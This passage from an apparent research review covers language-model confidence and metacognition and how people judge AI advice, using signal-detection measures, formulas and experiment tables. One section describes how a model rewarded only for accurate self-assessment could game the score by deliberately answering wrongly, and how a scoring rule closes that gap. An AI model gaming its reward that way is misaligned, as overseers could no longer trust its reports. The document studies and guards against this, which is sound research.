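In the most informative experiment, the researchers copied the network's activations at the line break from a question the model answered with low confidence into one it answered with high confidence. The model's stated confidence fell, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no such effect, so the activations at the line break hold information about confidence and not just about the topic.

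The researchers then blocked connections within the network and found that the position where the model writes its rating did not need direct access to the question or the answer. With a short prompt, blocking that position's access to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% in a control condition. The model therefore forms an evaluation right after answering and retrieves it when it writes its rating. Similar results in two other models suggest that this is not specific to Gemma.

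Stated confidence also reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas activations at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence was no better than the average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC2 of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

These experiments show that a model's stated confidence depends on the answer as well as the question. But the model may not be using information that only it has, since another model could read the same question and answer and judge how well they fit.

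In these experiments, the rating also came right after the answer, which may have made the answer easier to evaluate. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models on what they had said earlier in a conversation. For each word pair, the models either repeated a second word that the user had supplied or invented one. They then judged who had supplied each word and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

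When Gemma 3 12B did everything in one reply, the rank correlation between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.77. When it did the same steps over several turns, the correlation was −0.28, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. In a second experiment, the models finished the list before judging any words. Across 72,000 judgements, average confidence was almost the same for right and wrong judgements within a conversation. Telling the models after each judgement whether they were right helped them identify their own words, but it weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. A model's score on single questions may therefore be of little use for assessing its confidence in a long conversation.

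### Do models act on their confidence?

A model that works without supervision needs to use its confidence as well as report it. It might avoid a risky answer, decline to answer, or spend more effort on a problem it is unsure about.

Servajean and Servajean tested the first of these by repeating their three tasks with a warning in the prompt that one of the two answers carried a high risk if it was wrong. All three models became more reluctant to give that answer. GPT-5 changed most, with a criterion below −0.6 in every task when one answer was risky and above 0.6 when the other was. Of 27 comparisons between risk settings, 22 showed a clear shift in the expected direction.

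A model could shift its criterion without using its uncertainty, by switching some answers at random, but that would lower d′. For example, a judge with a d′ of 2 might answer "missing" for 84% of gapped sentences and 16% of intact ones. If the judge changes half of all "missing" answers at random, the rates fall to 42% and 8%, and d′ drops to 1.2. If the judge changes only the "missing" answers with the weakest evidence, d′ stays at 2. In the experiment, d′ clearly changed in only four of the 27 comparisons, three of which involved GPT-5. For the most part, then, the models seem to have given up their least certain answers.

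In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied when models decline to answer. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded the models' confidence. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, not to answer. The models' initial confidence predicted which questions they would decline, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of the alternative explanations.

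One of those alternatives was difficulty, which Kumaran and colleagues measured as GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options in different orders. This is a good control for GPT-4o but a weaker one for the other models, because different questions may be hard for them. Stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probabilities did, but it also helped predict whether a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities.

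They also added a "high confidence" pattern to Gemma's activations, which made it decline less often. Subtracting the pattern made it decline more often. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the pattern may act partly on the choice to decline and not only on confidence in the answer, because the researchers found it by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer over declining with questions on which it only barely preferred one.

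Models seem worse at adjusting their effort than at judging whether they are right. In the nine models that Cao and colleagues tested, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently write longer reasoning when their confidence was low. This may not be a mistake, since extra effort is wasted on a problem the model can't solve. To test whether extra effort would help, the researchers built an external program that decided for the model whether to put in more.

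The program worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one of the nine models whose confidence ratings passed every check for sensitivity and calibration. It collected one rating before the first attempt and another after each attempt, and a classifier fitted to 100 separate problems decided whether to accept the answer or try again. Each new attempt started with the earlier answers and the model's reasons for doubt, but without the earlier reasoning, which might have led it to repeat a mistake. If there were several attempts, a final step chose among the answers without access to the confidence ratings.

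On 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. Always making four attempts and having a model choose among them reached 53.7% at nearly twice the cost. The gain was greatest where the first attempt had low confidence, from 16% to 42%. Where confidence was high, accuracy fell from 67% to 64%.

It is less certain how much of the gain came from choosing the right problems to retry. In a smaller test on 100 problems, the full program reached 47.0%, and retrying at random with the same average number of attempts reached 45.7%. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

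### Training models for sensitivity

Training that improves a model's answers can make its confidence less informative. Liu and colleagues report that one group found long reasoning improved accuracy but made models worse at assessing their answers. Small models trained on the reasoning of larger ones also lost sensitivity.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained a model directly for sensitivity in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked the model a trivia question in one conversation and, in a separate one, whether it knew the answer. The training method creates many slightly altered copies of the model, scores each on both tasks, and moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that did best. It repeats this over many rounds.

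If a model were rewarded only for accurate self-assessment, it could score perfectly by answering every question wrongly and always saying "no", it did not know the answer. To prevent this, Park and colleagues gave one point for a right answer and another for a correct self-assessment. A right answer with a "yes" earns two points, a wrong answer with a "yes" earns none, and any answer with a "no" earns one. A model that says "no" therefore gains nothing by deliberately answering wrongly.

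The training made five small open models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families much better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. The main measure, a type 2 d′ calculated from "yes" and "no" replies, rose from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02. Fleming and Lau advise against this formula because it changes with metacognitive bias, but AUROC2 also rose, to about 0.75 in the three Qwen models. Some of the models became more accurate, which could have raised both measures. Higher accuracy cannot explain the result for the smallest Qwen model, whose type 2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell by one percentage point.

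Park and colleagues also checked whether the models had merely learned a response to one kind of prompt. They put the question in a single prompt that allowed "I don't know" as an answer, a format they had not used in training. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly or admitted ignorance appropriately in 78% of cases, up from 60%.

In a further test, the researchers taught the smallest Qwen model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, which it could not have seen before. They then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia, and its type 2 d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They take this as evidence that the model's self-assessment draws on its stored knowledge instead of on familiar words. However, the questions it could answer were largely those it had already seen, so its self-assessment might reflect whether the question was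 familiar, not whether it had learned the answer.

The trained models have at most 7 billion parameters, and the training raised their scores roughly to the level that larger models reach without it. On the same measure, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. Park and colleagues did not train any of these larger models, so it is unknown whether the method would raise their scores.

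## How well do people judge their own answers when they work with AI?

A person who oversees an AI makes two type 2 judgements, one about whether her own answer is right and one about whether the AI's answer is right. A radiologist who reads a scan before opening the AI's report needs the first to decide how firmly to hold her own view, and the second to decide whether to accept the report. Many studies of people working with AI cover only one of these judgements. Others record how confident people feel, but don't measure whether they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

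### Scoring the two judgements

Researchers score people's confidence in their own answers like any other confidence judgement, using AUROC2 to measure sensitivity. They measure bias as the difference between a person's average confidence and her accuracy, or between the number of answers she thinks she got right and the number she actually got right.

To measure how well a person judges whether the AI is right, researchers mark the AI's answers as correct or incorrect, instead of the person's own. She can rate her confidence in each AI answer, which again gives an AUROC2. More often, researchers record only whether she accepts or rejects the answer.

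When a question has two options and a person has seen the AI's answer, her judgement of that answer determines her judgement of her own. If the two answers agree, both are right or both are wrong. If they disagree, exactly one is right, so doubting the AI's answer means trusting her own. With more than two options, two different answers can both be wrong, so she may rightly doubt the AI without having a better answer. The two judgements also differ before she sees the AI's answer, when she must decide whether to ask for help using only her confidence in herself and her general impression of the AI.

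### Accepting advice as signal detection

Signal detection theory can treat right and wrong advice as two kinds of stimulus, like the gapped and intact sentences in the missing-word task. Accepting right advice is a hit, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. The usual formulas then give d′, which measures how well the overseer tells right advice from wrong, and c, which is negative if she leans towards accepting advice, whether or not it is right, and positive if she leans towards rejecting it.

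Suppose Ana and Ben each review 100 answers from an AI that gets 80 of them right:

| Overseer | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 72 | 8 | 80 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Ben | 64 | 16 | 80 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Ana, after a colleague praises the AI | 77 | 12 | 89 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

Ana and Ben both accept 80 answers, but Ana accepts half as many wrong ones as Ben. A manager who only counted acceptances would miss this difference. Ben accepts 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, which he could do by choosing at random.

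In the last row, Ana has become more willing to trust the AI but no better at spotting its mistakes. She would appear to improve, from 72 acceptances to 77, in an experiment that used only correct advice, and to get worse in one that used only wrong advice.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes another common way to score reliance, which counts only cases where the person answered first and the advice could have changed the outcome. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. The first figure is the hit rate and the second is one minus the false-alarm rate, so together they give d′ and c for these cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, uses a definition of appropriate reliance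 that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference.

An experiment with 240 people shows why both rates matter. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked participants to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. They followed the advice more often whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling right advice from wrong, so c fell without a matching rise in d′. Measuring only how often people followed right advice would have shown an improvement. People treated agreement between the two sources as a sign that the advice was right, although the AI was right on 75% of the cars whether its sources agreed or not.

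Values of d′ for advice are only approximate when people answer before they see the advice. The measure assumes that the evidence behind right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. On a two-option question, deciding whether to switch is a judgement about one's own first answer, and Fleming and Lau warn that the assumption doesn't hold for such judgements. Comparing the hit and false-alarm rates directly avoids it.

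### What people do when the AI disagrees

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this approach to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI contradicted people's judgement in about a third of cases. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

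A hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 20% give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. These figures are rough because they average over very different tasks, but they suggest that people had little sensitivity to the AI's errors and were reluctant to switch. Their reluctance led to more wrong answers. People disagreed with the AI in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those. They would have got those 21 right if they had always switched, but they got only between 17 and 18 of the 34 right.

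Berger and colleagues also give a formula for the accuracy of a person who receives advice:

accuracy = p × a + p × (1 − a) × (1 − F) + (1 − p) × a × H.

Here p is the person's accuracy without the AI, a is the AI's accuracy, and H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates when the two disagree. The three terms cover, in order, the cases where both are right, where the person rightly rejects the AI's advice, and where she rightly accepts it. The formula assumes that the person and the AI err independently and that she never changes an answer they agree on.

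Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. With the average rates from the ten datasets, her accuracy with advice is 75%, better than she does alone but worse than the AI. If her d′ stayed at 0.4 and she used the best possible threshold for accepting advice, she would reach just over 80%, about the same as the AI. To do clearly better than the AI, she needs more sensitivity, such as a d′ of 1.5, which would bring her to 85% with a neutral threshold.

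The best remedy therefore depends on the task. In one dataset, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI, and could have done much better just by accepting more advice. When people judged the sentiment of book reviews, they were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their threshold for accepting advice was already close to neutral, so only a large increase in sensitivity would have helped much.

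Berger and colleagues recommend a different procedure, in which one person and the AI answer separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. In a simulation on the same data, this procedure was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.5, hardly higher than before, so most of the gain seems to come from siding with the AI more often. The procedure also takes more work, because it needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

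People are somewhat sensitive to an AI's errors. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants questioned a GPT-3.5 model about its answers and moved less towards its guess when the guess was wrong, but there was no evidence that they became more accurate than the model alone.

### Fewer admissions of ignorance

An unsure person can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on whether access to AI affects that choice. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. Its answers were almost always wrong because the researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions.

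In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. The table gives the share of questions on which people said "I don't know" or otherwise gave no answer:

| Experiment | No payment, without AI | No payment, with AI | Payment, without AI | Payment, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
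| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Participants had to request the advice in the first four experiments. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the effect was just as large.

Without payment, people got 27.5% of questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI. They answered more questions with AI but got fewer right, so some people must have given up answers that would have been correct.

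Only experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 for people on their own and 75.9 for people with AI. With payment, it was 37.7 and 73.5. If the ratings are read as percentages, metacognitive bias in the unpaid groups was very different with AI: average confidence was close to accuracy for people on their own, who got 28% right, but about 66 points too high for people with AI, who got 10% right.

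Payment helped somewhat. In experiment 2, people asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and those with AI got 17% right instead of 10%. But they still declined to answer only 2% of the questions, although answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than even chance of being right. They lost an average of 6.4 cents per question, compared with 1.3 cents for people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues found no clear evidence in any of the three experiments for their prediction that payment would do less to encourage "I don't know" answers when AI was available.

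These results show that people's threshold for answering changed, but they can't show how well people tell right advice from wrong. Almost none of the advice was right, so the experiments give a false-alarm rate but no usable hit rate. Ben, in the earlier example, accepted 80% of wrong answers because he had no sensitivity. Someone with a d′ of 1.5 and a very low threshold would accept just as many wrong answers, but also 99% of right ones. Researchers could not tell these two people apart from the experiments' results. The experiments also don't report whether individual participants were less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so they measure bias but not sensitivity.

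It is also unclear whether the lower threshold for answering was unreasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues used bad advice to rule out sensible reliance on a good tool as an explanation for the results. But a participant who was used to AI being right had a reason to answer more often. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often answered correctly except on the hardest one. They acknowledge that they did not test whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually right.

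### Higher scores, similar self-monitoring

An experiment needs a mixture of right and wrong answers to measure sensitivity. To get one, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, used 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, on which ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) got about 68% right. In their second study, 245 people solved the problems with ChatGPT and 207 without it. Everyone rated their confidence in each answer and then estimated their total score, knowing that an accurate estimate would earn a bonus.

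| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (of 20) | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Average confidence in right answers | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| AUROC2 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

This study found similar bias and sensitivity in people who worked with ChatGPT and people who worked without it. Those with ChatGPT overestimated their score by 3.8 points and those without it by 3.9, since AI help raised scores and estimates by about the same amount. In both groups, people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones equally poorly.

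In their second study, Fernandes and colleagues added their own group without AI and found no difference in overconfidence between that group and people who used AI. The first study had seemed to show that AI makes people more overconfident, because its 246 participants, who all used ChatGPT, had about twice the bias of 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI in earlier research. But those earlier participants had been recruited separately, so the second study is better evidence.

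An equal AUROC2 doesn't necessarily mean that self-monitoring was equally efficient. AUROC2 usually rises with skill, so one might expect people who got 67% right to score higher than people who got 49% right. A standard M-ratio would correct for skill, but it can't be used here because the problems had five options, and it is unclear whose skill it should correct for.

In the first study, 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. For them, judging their own answers was much the same as judging ChatGPT's, so their confidence ratings mostly reflect how well they could detect its errors. They could not detect those errors well enough to improve on ChatGPT's performance, and in both studies people using ChatGPT scored slightly lower on average than ChatGPT did alone.

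In the second study, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more and had lower AUROC2 values. Both correlations were weak (about 0.2 in size) and relied on self-reported knowledge, but they give organisations no reason to prefer overseers who say they understand AI.

People who practise a skill with AI also have to judge how much of the work to do themselves. In an experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fraction arithmetic and then took a test without help. During practice, most of them could ask an AI assistant for hints or the full solution.

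Some participants also received messages about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds that people asked for a full solution and raised the odds of a right answer on the test by about 50%. The higher test scores show that people learned more arithmetic, but neither outcome measures bias or sensitivity, so these results don't show whether people became better at noticing their mistakes.

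### Confidence in oneself after taking advice

Advice from an AI can change people's confidence in their own ability as well as in the AI. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after writing each plan.

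In the first study, 200 people could ask to see a plan written by GPT-4, and they asked for 81% of the events. They were more likely to ask when they had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. Because people chose whether to see the advice, any later difference in confidence could reflect who asked for it rather than its effect. The second study therefore randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

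The researchers had removed one important step from each AI plan. In the first study, that step appeared in 30% of the plans people wrote without advice and 15% of those written with it. This suggests that many people did not check the AI's plan for gaps. Yet the plans written with advice were more complete overall, covering 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans written without it. People who took the advice therefore had some reason to feel more confident, even if they had missed the gap.

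Colombatto and colleagues also argue that advice weakened the link between confidence and quality. Among people who took the advice, those with more confidence in their own planning wrote slightly less complete plans. Among people who declined it, the relationship was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A simpler explanation for the negative relationship is that confident people copied less of the AI's plan, which was very detailed. People also gave the confidence ratings used in this comparison before they planned, so the ratings could not reflect how well the finished plan turned out. The experiments measured how confident people were and how their confidence was related to quality across plans, but not type 2 sensitivity. They also cannot show bias in the strict sense, because a confidence rating of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to a particular level of completeness.

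*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence that an AI expressed. The change persisted after the AI was gone. This too is a change in people's general level of confidence, and it does not teach them which of their own answers are wrong.

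### Training and selecting people for calibrated confidence

People who misjudge their own ability may reject advice they need. Koch also describes a study by He and colleagues of 249 people, in which those who overestimated their competence relied too little on AI. Correcting people's self-confidence might therefore improve their use of advice, even if the AI stays the same.

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies of people's confidence in their own answers. The first examined how appropriate self-confidence relates to appropriate reliance on AI, the second compared three methods of calibrating self-confidence, and the third measured how calibration affected decisions made with AI. The methods targeted calibration rather than metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration improved the joint performance of people and AI, and made reliance more rational "in some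 aspects".

Cau and Spano (2025) had less success with one of these methods in *Beyond Awareness*. In their first study, 128 people predicted the incomes of 20 individuals without AI. After each prediction, they learned whether they had been right and whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Overall, 90.6% were overconfident, 0.8% were underconfident and 8.6% were well calibrated, so an organisation that selected only well-calibrated people would have few to choose from.

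Twenty answers are also too few to reliably label a person overconfident or underconfident. Someone who is right 70% of the time in the long run will often get 60% or 80% right on a set of 20, and could easily be mislabeled by chance. Chance cannot explain, however, why so many more people erred in one direction than in the other.

Personality was not a reliable guide to accuracy or calibration. Cau and Spano compared people by how much they enjoy demanding thought and how readily they consider opposing evidence. Neither trait made a difference to accuracy or ECE in the first study. In the second, people who more readily considered opposing evidence made more accurate predictions and were less likely to reject good advice. People who enjoyed demanding thought rated their own abilities more highly but were no more accurate.

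The second study gave 159 people the same kind of feedback, then had them make 20 more predictions. One group continued without AI, and neither their accuracy nor their ECE improved. A second group made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's prediction and confidence, and both their accuracy and ECE improved. A third group received a form of AI help chosen to suit their calibration, which improved their accuracy but not their ECE.

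A person can learn from this kind of feedback that she is overconfident, but not which answers she should be less confident in. Cau and Spano scored confidence by expected calibration error (ECE), so their study cannot show whether anyone got better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones.

The improvement in ECE is not good evidence of better self-monitoring either. Cau and Spano attribute it to people shifting their predictions and confidence towards the AI's without assessing the advice critically. Because the AI's confidence was well calibrated, a person could improve her own ECE by copying its answers and confidence, even though she would also copy its mistakes.

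## How much could an AI's confidence improve a person's decisions?

People who work with an AI are usually poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and the AI's confidence could help them. Li and Steyvers calculated how much an ideal user could gain from knowing that confidence. In their model, a person answers a question, sees an AI's answer and confidence, and then chooses between the two answers.

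### The switch point

The person in the model knows that she is right with a fixed probability, c_h, and knows how often the AI is right at each confidence level. At one of these levels, the switch point, the AI is exactly as likely to be right as she is. She does best by keeping her own answer when the AI's confidence is below the switch point and taking the AI's answer otherwise.

Two numbers describe the AI: its accuracy, θ, and its metacognitive sensitivity, d. To define d, the model converts each confidence figure into log-odds, using logit(p) = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]. It assumes that the results follow two equally wide bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is d. It determines AUROC2:

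AUROC2 = Φ(d ÷ √2).

A d of 1 gives an AUROC2 of 0.76, and a d of 2 gives 0.92. The person's accuracy after she has seen the AI's answer is

joint accuracy = θ × [1 − Φ(r)] + c_h × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)],

where r = [logit(c_h) − logit(θ)] ÷ d − d ÷ 2.

Here r is the switch point's position relative to the peak of the curve for right answers. A share Φ(r) of the AI's right answers and a larger share, Φ(r + d), of its wrong answers fall below the switch point. So the AI is right and the person takes its answer in a share θ × [1 − Φ(r)] of cases. She keeps her own answer in the share of cases given in the brackets after c_h, and she is right in a proportion c_h of them.

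Suppose she is right 55% of the time and the AI 66%, with an AUROC2 of 0.89. Then d is 1.73 and r is −1.13, so 13% of the AI's right answers and 73% of its wrong ones fall below the switch point. She adopts a right answer from the AI in 57.5% of cases. She keeps her own answer in another 33% of cases and is right in 55% of those, which adds 18 percentage points to her accuracy. Her joint accuracy is 76%, 10 percentage points higher than the AI's alone.

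The same calculation for other AIs, with c_h still at 0.55, gives these results:

| AI accuracy (θ) | AUROC2 | Cases in which she keeps her own answer | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 29% | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 33% | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 45% | 0.77 |

When the AI's AUROC2 is 0.50, the person should always take its answer because it is more accurate than she is. The AI in the last row is no more accurate than she is, yet it is a better adviser than three of the four AIs that are right 66% of the time. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion.

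If the AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers perfectly, she could keep every right answer and replace every wrong one with her own, which is right 55% of the time. Joint accuracy would then reach its ceiling of θ + (1 − θ) × c_h, where θ is the AI's accuracy and c_h is hers. For the AI with 66% accuracy, the ceiling is 85%.

### What the formula leaves out

The AI's calibration does not appear in the formula, because the person already knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. If the AI is perfectly calibrated, her switch point is her own accuracy, 55%. Suppose an overconfident version of the same AI adds 2 to the log-odds of every confidence figure, so that it gives 90% where the calibrated version gives 55%. Her switch point moves to 90%, and her joint accuracy stays the same. A real user who didn't know about the overconfidence would take the AI's answer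 far too often.

Berger and colleagues predict accuracy from how often a person accepts right and wrong advice. Their formula is identical to this one if the hit rate is 1 − Φ(r) and the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(r + d). A person who judges advice only by the AI's confidence therefore has a d′ for telling right advice from wrong that equals the AI's d. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people's d′ was only about 0.4, which corresponds to an AUROC2 of 0.61. The best stated confidence in Cacioli's comparison of 33 language models had an AUROC2 of 0.81, or a d of about 1.2. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it suggests that a good model's confidence could be a much better guide to its errors than people's unaided judgement.

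A person's self-knowledge can be just as valuable. Suppose she is right on 90% of one half of the questions and 20% of the other half, and knows which half each question belongs to. Her average is still 55%. If she keeps her own answers in the first half and takes the 66% AI's answers in the second, she reaches 78%, even if the AI's confidence is uninformative. Li and Steyvers extended their model to people whose confidence varies in this way, and inversions still occur. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026) describes a study in which AI helped most when workers were less skilled but judged their own performance accurately.

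### A test with 110 people

Li and Steyvers tested their predictions with an online experiment. Participants watched three-second animations of moving dots in four colours and judged which colour was most common. They rated their confidence, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their answer and their rating. They saw the correct answer after every trial. Each person completed 100 trials with one of five simulated AIs, and each group had 21 to 23 people.

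The predictions in this table use each group's own accuracy before advice, so two of them differ slightly from the figures above:

| AI accuracy | AUROC2 | People before advice | People after advice | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

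Among the four groups whose AI was right 66% of the time, people did better when the AI's confidence was more sensitive, as predicted. The inversion also occurred, since people with the 55% AI did significantly better than people with any of the three 66% AIs whose confidence was less sensitive.

The results are close to the predictions. The largest shortfall, four percentage points, is in the group that had the most to gain. Averages for groups this small have standard errors of up to two points, so part of that shortfall could be chance. People could also do slightly better than the formula predicts by using variation in their own confidence, which the formula leaves out. This may be why the group with the uninformative AI scored 67% rather than the predicted 66%.

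Conditions were unusually favourable, however, because Li and Steyvers generated the AI's confidence artificially and gave people feedback on every trial, which let them learn what each level of confidence meant. Overseers often never find out whether an answer was right. Two of the AUROC2 values, 0.89 and 0.99, are also higher than any in Cacioli's comparison of language models, although some specialised decision models reach that range. People's final accuracy differed by only two points between AUROC2 values of 0.50 and 0.76, which are more typical of language models, and with groups of about 22 people, that difference could easily be chance.

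Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, also checked the model against real confidence ratings, using labels that people and image classifiers had given to distorted photographs. A computer paired each person with each classifier and, for every image, took the answer from whichever was usually more accurate at its level of confidence. Across 4,000 pairs, predicted and actual joint accuracy had a correlation of 0.92. Much of that correlation could reflect differences in accuracy among the people and among the classifiers. With accuracy held constant, the classifiers' sensitivity still improved the results, but only by about half as much as the model predicted. People's sensitivity had a similar effect. Because a computer made the choices, this doesn't show whether people would use the confidence ratings as well.

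### When people and AI find the same cases hard

The formula assumes that the person is right 55% of the time even on questions where the AI is unsure. If she and the AI struggle with the same questions, her own answer is a poor replacement for the AI's. In the worked example with an AUROC2 of 0.89, she keeps her own answer in 33% of cases. If she were right on 40% of these instead of 55%, joint accuracy would fall from 76% to 71%. If she could only guess among four options, it would fall to 66%, and the AI's confidence would bring no gain.

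*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a more general result for questions with two possible answers. Any fixed rule that turns the calibrated confidence of a person and an AI into a single answer will do worse than both of them in some situations, unless it practically always follows the same party.

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence. The AI is also perfectly calibrated, and it reports 80% confidence on half the questions and 60% on the other half. The switch-point rule takes the AI's answer on the first half and the person's on the second. If the person is right on all of the first half but only 40% of the second, the rule gives the right answer on 80% of the first half and 40% of the second. Its overall accuracy is then 60%, although the person and the AI would each be right 70% of the time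 alone.

According to Peng and colleagues, a guarantee needs more than calibration, such as independence between the two parties' predictions (which the switch-point formula assumes) or data on how often each party is right when they disagree. A rule can also safely follow a calibrated party that is completely certain, but this would let one party override only the other's obvious mistakes.

On realistic tasks, people and AI systems tend to make errors on the same items. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements on 3,957 items relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The groups were right on about 76% of the items Sonnet got right, but on only 37% of those it got wrong.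 If their errors had been independent, the groups would have been right and Sonnet wrong on about 22% of all items, but this happened on only 12.7%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which used a different set of tasks, reports a corresponding figure of only 8.9%.

This overlap can cancel the benefit of showing people the AI's confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people rightly followed the AI more often when its confidence was high. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low.

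### When the AI is much better than the person

An AI's confidence helps a person choose between its answer and her own only if hers is sometimes better. As c_h approaches zero, the switch point drops until she takes every answer from the AI, and joint accuracy equals θ regardless of the AI's sensitivity. Inversions are then impossible, because the most accurate AI is always the best adviser. Li and Steyvers illustrate this with a person who is right 1% of the time, and describe her as performing at chance. A 1% chance rate fits an open question, but a person guessing among four colours is right 25% of the time. By the formula, working with an AI that has 66% accuracy and an AUROC2 of 0.99, she could still raise joint accuracy to 73%, because a guess is better than an answer that is almost certainly wrong.

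The benefit also shrinks if the person stays the same and the AI improves. For a person who is right 55% of the time, the formula gives:

| AI accuracy | Joint accuracy if AUROC2 is 0.80 | Joint accuracy if AUROC2 is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| 80% | 81.8% | 89.1% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 96.9% |

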